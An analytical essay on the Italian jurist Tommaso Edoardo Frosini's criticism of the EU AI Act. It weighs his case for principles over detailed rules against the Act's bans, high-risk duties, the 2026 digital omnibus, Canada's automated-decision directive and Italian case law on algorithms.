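# Tommaso Edoardo Frosini on the EU AI Act and the European model of regulation

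## Frosini's writings and the law they address

Tommaso Edoardo Frosini is an Italian professor of comparative public law who argues that the European Union regulates artificial intelligence in too much detail and relies too heavily on sanctions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Frosini's criticism comes mainly from two essays, *L'orizzonte giuridico dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The legal horizon of artificial intelligence", 2022) and *L'ordine giuridico del digitale* ("The legal order of the digital", 2023). Both comment on the draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in April 2021 (the 2021 proposal). No later article, talk or newspaper column by Frosini on the AI Act has been found, so the available criticism predates the law's adoption in 2024.

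### From internet access to artificial intelligence

Frosini holds the chair of comparative public law at Suor Orsola Benincasa University in Naples. His work on AI grew out of his work on the internet. In 2000 he published an article on technology and constitutional freedoms, and in a paper for a Rome round table on 30 November 2010 he argued for a constitutional right of access to the internet. He has returned to that subject repeatedly, and *Liberté Egalité Internet*, which collects his papers on it, reached its third edition in 2023.

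In 2023 Frosini restated the right to internet access as having two sides. The first is part of freedom of expression, because nobody can speak freely online without first getting online. The second is a social right, comparable to schooling or health care, which governments have to pay for through investment and education. For the first side he cites the US Supreme Court in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) and a June 2009 decision of France's Conseil constitutionnel. The French decision supports him better than the American one, which struck down a ban on indecent material online and involved no dispute about connections. Frosini admires how the judges in both cases relied on eighteenth-century texts, the First Amendment and the French Declaration of 1789, without needing new ones.

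That resembles the technique he later recommends for AI, in which interpreters would adapt a few general norms to new machines. The social side of the access right calls for public spending, which is hard to reconcile with reading the later essays as an attack on the state as such.

Frosini takes much of his vocabulary from the legal philosopher Vittorio Frosini, whose *Cibernetica diritto e società* ("Cybernetics, law and society") was first published in 1968. Frosini describes it as the first book in Italy on its subject and among the first in Europe. Its opening chapter concerns "artificial law", which Vittorio Frosini contrasted with natural law, as the Greeks contrasted *techne* (human making) with *physis* (nature). Artificial law would turn legal reasoning entirely into technique, a perfectly objective intelligence without passions. Vittorio Frosini thought this was a model but also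 something of a myth, attractive in technologically advanced societies and suspect to jurists with a humanist training. He favoured engaging with it. Frosini quotes the passage at length in 2022 and adds that its themes have grown since then but not changed.

Frosini draws on Vittorio Frosini in other ways. In 1981 Vittorio Frosini developed the idea of *libertà informatica*, a positive freedom to use computers to give and obtain information, and Frosini's right of access applies that idea. The title of the 2022 essay adapts that of Vittorio Frosini's 2000 article on the legal horizon of the internet. On 27 April 2022, about two weeks after the essay appeared, Frosini chaired a seminar on the 1968 book, according to the announcement in DIMT's *Cibernetica, diritto e società* (2022). In 2023 he published a study of Vittorio Frosini as jurist and humanist. He also inherited some of Vittorio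 Frosini's attitude to technology. Both start from the view that lawyers should engage with a new technology and that alarm about it needs justifying.

### The essays of 2022 and 2023

The first essay came out on 12 April 2022 in *BioLaw Journal* and also appeared that year in *Diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica*, an Italian journal of information law. Frosini aims to extend his earlier work on the internet to AI. He opens with user figures for Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter to argue that the change cannot be undone, then discusses artificial law, the use of algorithms by courts and public offices, and the 2021 proposal. The last part covers privacy and the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. He considers it ill-suited to AI because it relies on consent to a specific use, which does not match the way data now flow. He ends by suggesting that AI could perhaps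 regulate privacy, with an algorithm that detects sensitive data being used without consent and blocks the operation. He calls this idea a provocation and had already put it forward in another 2022 article, *La privacy nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

Frosini devotes about two of the essay's ten pages to commentary on the proposal itself. He says that he will go "by flashes" and point out its shortcomings, and he leaves fuller commentary for when the regulation is in force.

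The second essay is more than twice as long and much wider in scope. It appeared in the first issue of *Giurisprudenza costituzionale* for 2023, and its title plays on Natalino Irti's *L'ordine giuridico del mercato* ("The legal order of the market", 1998). Irti had described the market as a body of norms whose final shape is for politics and legislation to decide, rather than for courts or legal scholars. Frosini, by contrast, argues that a structured code of norms is the least suitable way to create order in digital markets. Most of the essay surveys rights in the internet age (access, expression, privacy, the right to be forgotten), and later sections cover AI, democracy and disinformation.

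Much of the 2023 essay repeats the 2022 text, often word for word, including the user figures, the example of someone buying a flat in Miami from an armchair on the Sicilian island of Filicudi, and nearly all of the discussion of AI. Frosini lists the AI regulation among those the EU has already passed, although it was still a draft, but on a later page copied from 2022 he describes the EU as still preparing to act. On that page he also promises to explain his doubts about the regulation further on, but the explanation and his remarks on individual bans appear only in the earlier essay. The 2023 essay therefore does not re-examine the proposal, and the evidence for his criticism of particular provisions is those two pages from 2022.

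The second essay adds an alternative. Frosini compares the law of the internet to the *lex mercatoria*, the customary law of medieval merchants. Users would largely regulate themselves, and state law would support them when they asked for it or needed it. He concedes that this may look too optimistic, and he places himself among the dissenters.

Across the two essays, Frosini argues that digital technology needs a legal order, but that legislators should build it from rules of principle, short general norms that state aims and limits and leave their application to courts and practice. Detailed rules, which specify duties, procedures and penalties case by case, go out of date too fast. Most norms should be promotional rules, which encourage an activity through incentives, and the first aim of a law on AI should be to avoid holding back research and development. Frosini bases this view on the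 doctrine of minimal law, which he takes from the Italian jurist Bruno Leoni. It holds that majorities impose legislation and that too much of it endangers liberty, including the liberty to do business. (The English abstract of Frosini's 2022 essay recommends "animal legislation", evidently a slip for "minimal".) He thinks the EU has taken the opposite course, both to this doctrine and to the United States, and that the demand for pervasive regulation amounts to a new statism. He nonetheless accepts a ban on subliminal manipulation and grants that the proposal has merits. He also wants more competition in a market where, by his figures, Google holds 88% of search advertising.

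### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without a national statute. The EU adopted it under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Iannuzzi (2025), a constitutional lawyer at Roma Tre University, argues in *L'AI Act nell'ecosistema normativo europeo in tema di digitale* that the Act's further aim, a "digital humanism" with fundamental rights at its centre, goes beyond what a market power can support.

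The AI Act takes a risk-based approach. The Council, which represents the national governments, summarised it this way: the greater the risk of harm to society, the stricter the rules. Masciullo quotes that sentence in a hostile commentary, *Regolamento europeo sull'IA*. The Act prohibits the practices in its highest risk category, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their social behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. The next category is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A provider may put such a system on the market only after meeting duties on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it. Iannuzzi regards that article as a strong recognition of a right to human intervention that derives from the GDPR.

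Iannuzzi divides AI systems into banned, high-risk and minimal-risk ones, but the Act has a further group between the last two that carries only transparency duties. This group includes chatbots, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds almost nothing for minimal-risk systems such as an ordinary spam filter.

Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. A company outside the EU must comply if it sells its system in the EU, or if people there use what the system produces. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, private non-professional use, or systems built solely for scientific research. Legislators added the research exemption after the 2021 proposal, and it addresses at least part of Frosini's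 worry about inhibiting research.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and neither of Frosini's essays discusses the subject.

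The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while each member state chooses its own authorities to supervise high-risk systems. Italy chose two government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. Iannuzzi thinks this choice makes sense if the government wants to steer innovation, but objects that agencies answerable to a government lack the independence needed to protect rights. Fines for breaking the bans can reach 35 million euros or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

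### From proposal to law

The Commission prepared for the law with a white paper in February 2020, and the European Parliament with resolutions on ethics and civil liability that October. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Frosini worked from this text, which Finocchiaro (2023) cites as COM(2021) 206. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single version. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December, Parliament approved the result in March 2024, and the Council gave its final consent on 21 May.

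The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Carlone (2025) notes in *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, a briefing for the regional council of Umbria. Its rules apply in stages, as Ciccia Romito (2025) describes in *Intelligenza artificiale*. Under the Act's timetable, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the rest. Several dozen senior managers and a group of start-up founders asked the EU to "stop the clock". Iannuzzi reports that they complained of bureaucracy and conflicting interpretations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

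The AI Act grew longer over three years of negotiation. Frosini counted 89 recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), 85 articles and 9 annexes in the proposal, and called it a thicket in which even a trained jurist struggles to find a way. The final Act has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. AssoSoftware (2025), a trade association for Italian software companies, published a policy paper of more than fifty pages to explain it.

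Frosini gets one detail of his count wrong. He gives Article 4 of the proposal 44 paragraphs, but the 44 items are definitions in Article 3. The final Act has 68 definitions. Such counts prove little on their own, because a definition can narrow a duty as easily as widen it, recitals impose no duties, and some of the added text, such as the research exemption, lightens the law. But nobody can read the AI Act by itself. Iannuzzi, who is far more sympathetic to the European project than Frosini, insists that it forms a system with the EU's laws on data, platforms and cybersecurity, so a company that has worked through all 113 articles may still have several other regulations to read.

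## The case for principles over detailed rules

Frosini begins his case for principles by arguing that detailed rules quickly go out of date. His example, in 2022, was the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook was then promoting, where people would try on and buy goods in three dimensions. Instead, ChatGPT overtook the draft AI Act when OpenAI released it seven months after the essay appeared. If anything, the fact that a specialist in technology law guessed so poorly is evidence that lawmakers cannot see far ahead.

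Frosini also objects to long regulations because they are hard to apply, both for users of digital platforms and for the companies that run them. He treats the GDPR as a warning, arguing that the global online companies have mastered its complexities while its bureaucracy crushes small European firms. This is plausible, since a firm with ten employees has to read the same articles as a firm with ten thousand. He quotes Thomas Ramge and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who write that the GDPR is helping the digital giants, but he gives no figures for compliance costs or market shares.

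Both complaints draw on Leoni's doctrine of minimal law. In *Freedom and the Law* (1961), Leoni preferred law that judges and jurists develop from actual disputes, as in ancient Rome and English common law, to law that a majority enacts. Frosini mainly borrows the doctrine's economic side, the liberty to do business, which he thinks matters especially in the digital sector because so much growth and employment depend on it.

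These reasons support different remedies. If technology changes faster than the law, the law should be easy to amend, whatever its length. If the text is hard to read, the drafters should write it more clearly and coordinate it better with other laws. Only Leoni's objection supports having less law even where the existing law is clear and up to date. It would also count against many promotional rules, since a majority must also enact subsidies and tax credits.

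Frosini concludes that the law should set principles rather than detailed rules. It should balance the interests at stake and leave room for research, especially medical research, because AI already helps with diagnosis and treatment. He says the law should be "stable but not still", a phrase adapted from the American jurist Roscoe Pound, who wrote in 1923 that the law must be stable and yet cannot stand still.

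Frosini would also have liked the proposal to include more rules promoting AI, though he names no particular incentive. The EU had adopted some elsewhere. A few paragraphs earlier, he lists the April 2021 regulation that funds the Digital Europe programme from 2021 to 2027, whose specific objectives include AI. The EU put most of its encouragement for AI into spending laws like this one and most of the duties it imposes into the AI Act, so anyone who reads only the Act will think the European approach is more punitive than it is.

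### Merchant law as a model

In 2023 Frosini also described who would make the rules if legislators made fewer. He builds on the 1996 argument by American legal scholars David Johnson and David Post that cyberspace is a distinct place for legal purposes and that its users can develop their own ways of governing themselves. Frosini calls the digital counterpart of medieval merchant law a *lex informatica*. He uses "co-regulation" for the state laws that would back up the users' own rules, and presents it as an application of subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority steps in only where a lower one cannot manage.

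Frosini cites Lawrence Lessig among the theorists of co-regulation, though Lessig fits his case awkwardly. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argues that software already constrains people online much as law does, and that cyberspace would drift towards tighter control if governments left it alone.

The model is even harder to apply to AI than to the internet. Medieval merchants met repeatedly at the same fairs, bought as well as sold, and could refuse to trade with someone who cheated. But a job applicant rejected by software did not choose the software, may not know that the employer used it, and has no dealings with the company that built it. Frosini does not say whether the "users" who would write the rules for such a system are the applicants, the employers or the developers. He also does not say who would settle disputes, what penalties they could impose, or who would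 decide that people need the state's help when they have not asked for it. And where one company dominates a market, as Frosini himself complains, the rules for its users are mostly its terms of service.

The AI Act contains a more modest form of co-regulation. For high-risk systems, it sets fairly general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies that include industry. Authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially published standard complies with the law. This arrangement is closer to what Frosini recommends than his description of the proposal suggests, and it caused much of the Act's later trouble.

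### Canada's six-monthly review

Frosini's one worked example of a law that keeps changing is Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021), in force since April 2019. He praises it because its text called for an automatic review "every 6 months".

The directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments and does not bind private companies. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not to the tax agency. It covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or may enter the country. A government can revise instructions to its own staff fairly freely, but a company that has to redesign a product each time the rules change will want more warning.

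It also takes a risk-based approach with detailed rules, much like the European one on a smaller scale, rather than offering a short statement of principles. Departments must complete a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, and an appendix sets out what each level requires. At the two upper levels, a human must make the final decision. At the highest, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, must also approve the system before it is used.

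The six-monthly review did not last. In spring 2022, around the time Frosini's essay came out, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, three members of the secretariat's staff, recommended ending it. Theirs was the third review, although the schedule called for about six by then. They say in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the reviews had improved the text but came too often. Departments had adopted automated systems slowly and published only five impact assessments, so there was little experience to learn from. The amendments that followed the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the use of AI in government had changed considerably. The team was almost permanently in "review mode" and had less time to help departments apply the rules. Frequent changes also made it harder for departments and the public to plan.

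The Canadian government accepted the recommendation. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), in effect since 25 April 2023, require a review every two years and allow the government's chief information officer to request an extra one. When Frosini reused the passage in 2023, he kept Pound's phrase but dropped the Canadian example.

Canada's experience shows that scheduling frequent reviews may produce little actual change. It does not refute the case for regular revision, since the staff wanted to keep a review and only slow it down. The EU proposed and passed a substantial amendment to the AI Act in less than eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, which is under half the time Canada needed for its first revision of an internal directive.

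### Review clauses and sandboxes

Frosini contrasts the Canadian review with the 2021 proposal, which he says provided for possible revision through regulatory sandboxes. The two do not seem to him the same, and he is right, but he misdescribes the proposal. Its Article 84 required the Commission to consider every year whether to amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission also had to report on the whole regulation three years after it began to apply and every four years after that, and to propose changes where developments in technology called for them.

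Two other articles let the Commission update parts of the law without a new legislative procedure. Article 7 allowed it to add uses to Annex III if they fell within the eight areas already listed and posed a comparable risk. Article 4 allowed it to update the list of AI techniques in Annex I.

Frosini could have made the better criticism that these clauses covered only the lists, not the main structure. The Commission could add a new high-risk use in recruitment, but it could not change a provider's duties or add a ban. Four years is also a long time between general reviews in this field. Article 112 of the final Act extends the yearly assessment to the bans, and legislators referred to that clause in 2026 when they added new bans, but adding them still required an ordinary law.

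A sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The proposal asked the authorities to report what they had learned, including about how the regulation worked, so sandboxes could contribute to a revision, though they were not the procedure for making one. Under the final Act, a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fine, though it remains liable for damage to others. This exemption from fines is a promotional rule in Frosini's sense. National governments have been slow to set up sandboxes. The 2024 text gave each of them until August 2026 to have one running, and the deadline is now August 2027.

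### General-purpose models and the revised timetable

The best evidence for the argument from speed is the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission's detailed draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. Large language models did not fit because they have no single intended purpose. The Council and Parliament added the chapter during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. As Frosini's argument would predict, the draft did not cover the most important change in its field, which came within two years of publication. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, the law would have needed a major amendment almost at once.

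A law of principles would have worked better in one respect, because a general duty to avoid endangering people's rights would have applied to ChatGPT on the day of its release. But that duty would not have settled who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds a recruitment tool on it, and the tool discriminates. The second company cannot assess the model without information that only the first has. The new chapter requires the first company to supply that information, and a court would have difficulty deriving such a specific duty from a principle before any harm had occurred.

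The chapter may itself become outdated. Better training methods could make its computing threshold for models with "systemic risk" obsolete, although the Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law. The Commission had not yet requested technical standards for these models by October 2026. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

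The second event is the revised timetable for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council signed the amending law, known as the digital omnibus, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most duties for high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028.

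The EU failed to put its complicated law into practice on time, but this supports Frosini less than it first appears to, because slow institutions caused the delay more than fast technology did. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that supervise and certify systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament lists the rest as still in development. Companies therefore faced general requirements without the detail on how to comply, and a shorter law with broader terms would have made things worse for them.

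Other parts of the omnibus are closer to Frosini's view. The 2024 text required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Companies now have to take measures to support it, and the Commission and national governments are to help with training and materials. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. The omnibus also simplifies the registration of some systems and lets all small and medium-sized companies use a lighter form of quality management that was previously available only to the smallest.

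The same law also lengthened the Act by adding bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators cited developments since 2024. The recital that defines the scope of these bans runs over four pages of the signed text. Technology had changed, as Frosini said it would, and legislators responded with more detail so that providers would know exactly what they had to prevent.

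Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels has only given itself more time. That is largely right for high-risk systems. The omnibus narrows some definitions and lets the Commission remove duties that duplicate those in other safety laws, but most of the original requirements will still apply when the new dates arrive.

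### Who decides when the law is short

Frosini willingly accepts the usual objection to principles, that the courts will have to work out the details if the legislature does not. He trusts the constitutional safeguards of liberal democracies, which he compares to antibodies, and he cites four 2019 judgments on algorithms in public administration by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. The judges held that an algorithm is a rule made by humans and that a court must be able to check whether the whole automated process was correct.

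These cases show that judges can handle new technology without a special law, but also that their rulings can come late. The first dispute concerned the placement of teachers under a 2015 law, and the Council of State decided it four years later. A teacher wrongly sent to the far end of the country has to live with the decision in the meantime, and a software company learns what the law required only after it has sold the product. The EU's 27 national court systems could also read the same principle differently for years before the EU's Court of Justice settled the matter. In 2023 Frosini complained that some EU digital rules leave so much to the member states that they resemble directives, which each state carries out through its own legislation. A law of principles would have the same defect to a greater degree.

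The Italian scholars Frosini quotes are divided on the question, and several give him less support than he suggests. Antonio D'Aloia writes that the AI revolution needs a response based on rights and principles, and Frosini agrees. But D'Aloia compares this response to the welfare state, which arose in response to the industrial revolution and which governments built with a great deal of detailed legislation. Beniamino Caravita di Toritto insists that a court must be able to examine an algorithm's data and assumptions. That requires records, which is partly why the AI Act imposes documentation duties. Andrea Simoncini goes further, arguing that uncertainty about a technology's harms is no reason to leave it unregulated and that protection must therefore come before the product.

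Carlo Casonato and Barbara Marchetti, whose commentary on the proposal Frosini calls clear and precise, found some of the proposal's terms too open. They wrote that indeterminate concepts bring flexibility and therefore leave the member states room for manoeuvre. Frosini repeats this criticism when he attacks the vague exceptions to the bans. The criticism is hard to reconcile with his general case for principles over detailed rules, because the remedy for a vague exception is a more detailed one. He could answer that he wants broad terms where the law governs private initiative and exact terms where it gives power to the state. That would be a coherent liberal position, but he never draws the distinction.

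Leoni offers a better defence of principles than any Frosini uses in 2022. He distinguished two kinds of legal certainty. A precisely worded statute tells people exactly where they stand today, but a new majority can change it tomorrow. Law that courts develop slowly is less exact but more dependable over the years, and long-term investors need that dependability. The AI Act's high-risk duties are a good example of the first kind. The Act gave an exact date for them, but legislators moved it by sixteen months in the omnibus, which took effect six days before that date. Companies that had prepared on time paid for compliance earlier than they needed to. Still, Leoni's kind of certainty depends on a long series of decided cases, and courts have hardly begun to produce one for most uses of AI.

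## Banned uses, risk and fundamental rights

Frosini comments on three bans in Article 5 of the 2021 proposal. He accepts the ban on subliminal manipulation, but he thinks the bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police leave the authorities too much discretion. His account closely follows *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di regolamento dell'Unione Europea*, a commentary by two Trento professors, Casonato and Marchetti (2021), and at one point he mistakes their wording for the law's.

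### Manipulation

The proposal banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through techniques they cannot consciously perceive, and systems that exploit a group's weaknesses due to age or disability. Casonato and Marchetti point out that both bans applied only where the system could cause physical or psychological harm. Frosini finds the ban understandable, especially where the victims are vulnerable, and remarks only that subliminal manipulation is hard to identify.

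The final Act partly deals with that difficulty. Article 5 now also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, so a regulator no longer has to show that the victim could not perceive them. However, the harm must now be "significant", so the problem of identification that Frosini noticed now concerns the harm more than the technique. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the harm can be financial, and authorities should judge its scope, intensity and duration case by case. Toscano (2025), in *Oltre il risk-based approach*, objects that some manipulation remains lawful because it falls below the threshold. This is true, but a ban without any threshold could catch a good deal of ordinary advertising.

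### Social scoring

Frosini complains that the proposal banned social scoring by public authorities "only in principle", which he calls a bland and indeterminable expression. Casonato and Marchetti used that phrase to summarise a conditional ban, and it did not appear in Article 5 itself. The article forbade authorities to rate people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating led to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city that refused a family a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines would have broken the rule, but a tax office that used tax records to decide whom to audit probably would not have.

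So his complaint about the wording fails. A better objection is that officials have to decide which settings are "unrelated" and which treatment is "disproportionate". The final Act keeps both conditions almost unchanged, and its main change is to apply the ban to companies as well as public authorities. The guidelines settle some cases, and Toscano reports, for example, that a lender may use relevant data to assess someone's creditworthiness.

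### Biometric identification by police

Facial recognition was already controversial when the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021), the Greens and campaigners such as Reclaim Your Face wanted a total ban in public spaces, while others thought the technology useful for public security if the law set strict limits. The Commission proposed a ban with three exceptions. Police would be allowed to identify people in real time in publicly accessible places when strictly necessary to search for particular victims of crime, prevent a specific danger, or find suspects in certain serious crimes.

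Frosini mentions the exceptions for victims and for dangers, and comments that a "specific danger" could cover a great deal. He leaves out most of the limits. As Casonato and Marchetti explain, the danger also had to be substantial and imminent, and had to either threaten someone's life or safety or be a terrorist attack. The police had to weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for people's rights, and a court or an independent authority had to authorise each use.

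The exception for suspects, which Frosini does not mention, deserved more criticism. It applied to the 32 types of offence on the European arrest warrant list if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list includes murder and terrorism, but also fraud, product counterfeiting and the forging of official documents. The final Act replaces it with a list of 16 offences that leaves out fraud and forgery, and raises the threshold to four years. It also requires the police to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, and forbids decisions based solely on the system's output if they have an adverse legal effect on someone.

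Part of Frosini's objection still applies to the final Act, which allows live identification against a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack, a looser standard than "imminent". In urgent cases the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. The ban also has gaps that he does not discuss. According to slides on the proposal published by the Council of the EU, the biometric ban covered only the use of these systems, only by law enforcement, and only in physical spaces. It never covered searches of recorded footage, which the final Act allows under separate conditions.

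The same slides show that each country could decide whether to permit the exceptions, and whether and how much to fine its own public authorities for breaking any of the bans. The final Act keeps both choices. A company that breaks a ban therefore risks a fine of millions of euros, while a police force may risk no fine, depending on the country. This supports Frosini's distrust of state power better than the phrases he picked out.

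### The high-risk rules he passes over

Casonato and Marchetti describe the rules for high-risk systems as the central and largest part of the proposal. Neither of Frosini's essays analyses these rules, so he judges only the bans, the top tier of the risk-based approach. Yet his worry about medical research and diagnosis depends much more on the high-risk rules than on the bans.

The omission also weakens Frosini's conclusion that the rules serve to put the management of AI in the hands of the state and its supervisory bodies. Under the proposal, the providers of most high-risk systems would have checked their own compliance, with outside bodies involved only in exceptional cases. Critics concerned with rights usually complain that this gives companies too much control. The high-risk rules also constrain the state, because a biometric system that police may use under an exception is still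 high-risk and has to meet the same duties on data, documentation and human oversight.

### Principles and discretionary rules

Frosini prefers general norms but complains about vague ones, and a remark in the 2022 essay offers a way to reconcile these positions. He writes that the bans are "not principles, but discretionary rules", and adds that discretion the state exercises through AI could degenerate into arbitrary power.

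The distinction between principles and discretionary rules is reasonable, even though both may use open terms. A principle such as human dignity limits what an authority may do, and a judge can hold the authority to it. A discretionary rule gives an authority power to act when it decides that certain conditions are met.

Simoncini (2025) gives another reason to separate them in *AI Act e digital constitutionalism*. He says that political compromises left some provisions of the final Act deliberately vague and postponed the real choices to later technical acts. He compares this to what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called a dilatory compromise, in which legislators pass an empty formula because they cannot agree on the substance. Such a formula differs from a principle, which at least states an aim that legislators share.

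But the distinction fits the clauses Frosini attacks rather badly. The word "disproportionate" in the ban on social scoring refers to proportionality, one of the best-established principles of EU law, and is meant to restrain the authorities. The police exceptions do grant power, but detailed rules limit it: a list of offences, a minimum sentence and a 24-hour deadline. Between 2021 and 2024, legislators narrowed the exception for suspects by making Article 5 longer. A rule that simply let police identify people where "necessary and proportionate" would have left them more discretion. A total ban would be short and strict, but Frosini does not ask for one.

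Casonato and Marchetti also draw a milder conclusion than Frosini, who is worried about coercion. Just after the passage on indeterminate terms that he quotes, they warn of legal uncertainty. Without a common practice, they say, such terms could lead countries to apply the law differently and cause more litigation.

### Protection before or after the harm

Simoncini modelled his principle of constitutional precaution on environmental law. Its first half, that uncertainty does not excuse a failure to regulate, is modest because it leaves open how much regulation is right. Even a supporter of minimal law could accept it. The second half, that protection must be in place before anyone builds the applications, goes much further.

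One harm Frosini has in mind is discrimination by algorithm, which he compares to the fallacy, associated with David Hume, of deriving what ought to be from what is. For example, if a bank trains software on its past lending decisions, the software will use the old pattern as the standard for new applicants, even if that pattern was unfair.

Frosini answers in the same words in both essays. "All true, all right," he writes, but he suspects that Simoncini is viewing the problem as a "domestic jurist". He says AI is a global matter and already operates in countries whose constitutional safeguards he trusts. Its use there shows that those constitutions allow it, but not that the safeguards work. As evidence that they do, he cites the Council of State's 2019 rulings and Article 22 of the GDPR.

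The rulings are good evidence, though limited. In the first, no. 2270, the judges welcomed automation in public offices but held that the public and the courts must be able to understand the rule a program applies, including who wrote it, how it reaches decisions, and which data and priorities it uses. Nobody could explain how the education ministry's software had assigned teachers to posts, and the judges treated this as enough to invalidate the procedure. In nos. 8472, 8473 and 8474, they set out three requirements. People must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand its logic. A human must be able to check and overturn the result. The administration must also guard against discrimination, for instance by correcting errors in the data. The judges held that the software makers' trade secrets did not override these requirements.

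However, the judges took the requirement of human involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR, which is part of the detailed regulation Frosini criticises elsewhere.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Frosini mentions the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, and there is a third for decisions that EU or national law authorises. He sees the article as a limit on the power of algorithms over human choices, but the word "solely" weakens it. If an official approves the software's suggestion after a glance, the office can argue that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on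 it.

Simoncini considers the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act a weaker version of this right, while Iannuzzi thinks more highly of it. Simoncini's view seems more accurate, because Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible but does not entitle the person affected to demand it.

Court rulings after the event also have limits that Frosini does not consider. The Council of State could ask for the rule behind the school software because people had written one. Casonato (2019), in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, describes the harder case of a system that learns from data, where people can see the result but not trace the steps that led to it. A court can annul such a decision for lack of reasons, but it cannot tell whether the decision was right. Toscano notes that common techniques for explaining these systems build a simpler model around a single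 decision, and that their explanations can be unstable or unfaithful to the original system.

Italian law already requires courts and public offices to give reasons for their decisions. Casonato would extend that duty to any public or private decision that affects someone's legal position. Article 86 of the final Act does this in part. For most high-risk uses, it lets a person harmed by a decision ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

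Discrimination is also hard to prove from a single case. A woman who is refused a loan cannot tell from the refusal that the bank's software turns down women more often than men. Somebody has to compare thousands of results, which is possible only if the bank has kept records from the start. Some harms cannot be reversed. If the police scan the crowd at a demonstration, a court can order them to delete the data, but it cannot help the people who stayed at home because they expected the cameras.

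Prior checks catch only the problems that somebody thought to look for. Courts will have to deal with the rest, and their most useful evidence will often be the records that prior rules made companies keep. Simoncini has moved some way towards Frosini. In 2025 he complained of "regulatory hypertrophy" and warned that companies would evade the AI Act or leave for other markets if compliance cost too much. But he wants simpler rules so that companies will follow them, and he insists that this would strengthen the protection of rights.

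### Rights as risks to be weighed

Toscano, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Catania, criticises the AI Act from the opposite side, arguing that its risk-based approach "de-constitutionalises" fundamental rights. A constitution treats these rights as limits that no power may cross, whereas the Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of violating them, and then lets companies accept the risk that remains. The question changes from whether a system violates human dignity to how much risk of a violation is tolerable.

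Toscano finds an example in the guidelines on social scoring, which cover whether a score treats an individual fairly but not how it affects society as a whole. When everyone expects to be scored, people conform and trust each other less. Toscano would instead recognise a right to human interaction and require developers to build dignity and equality into their systems from the start.

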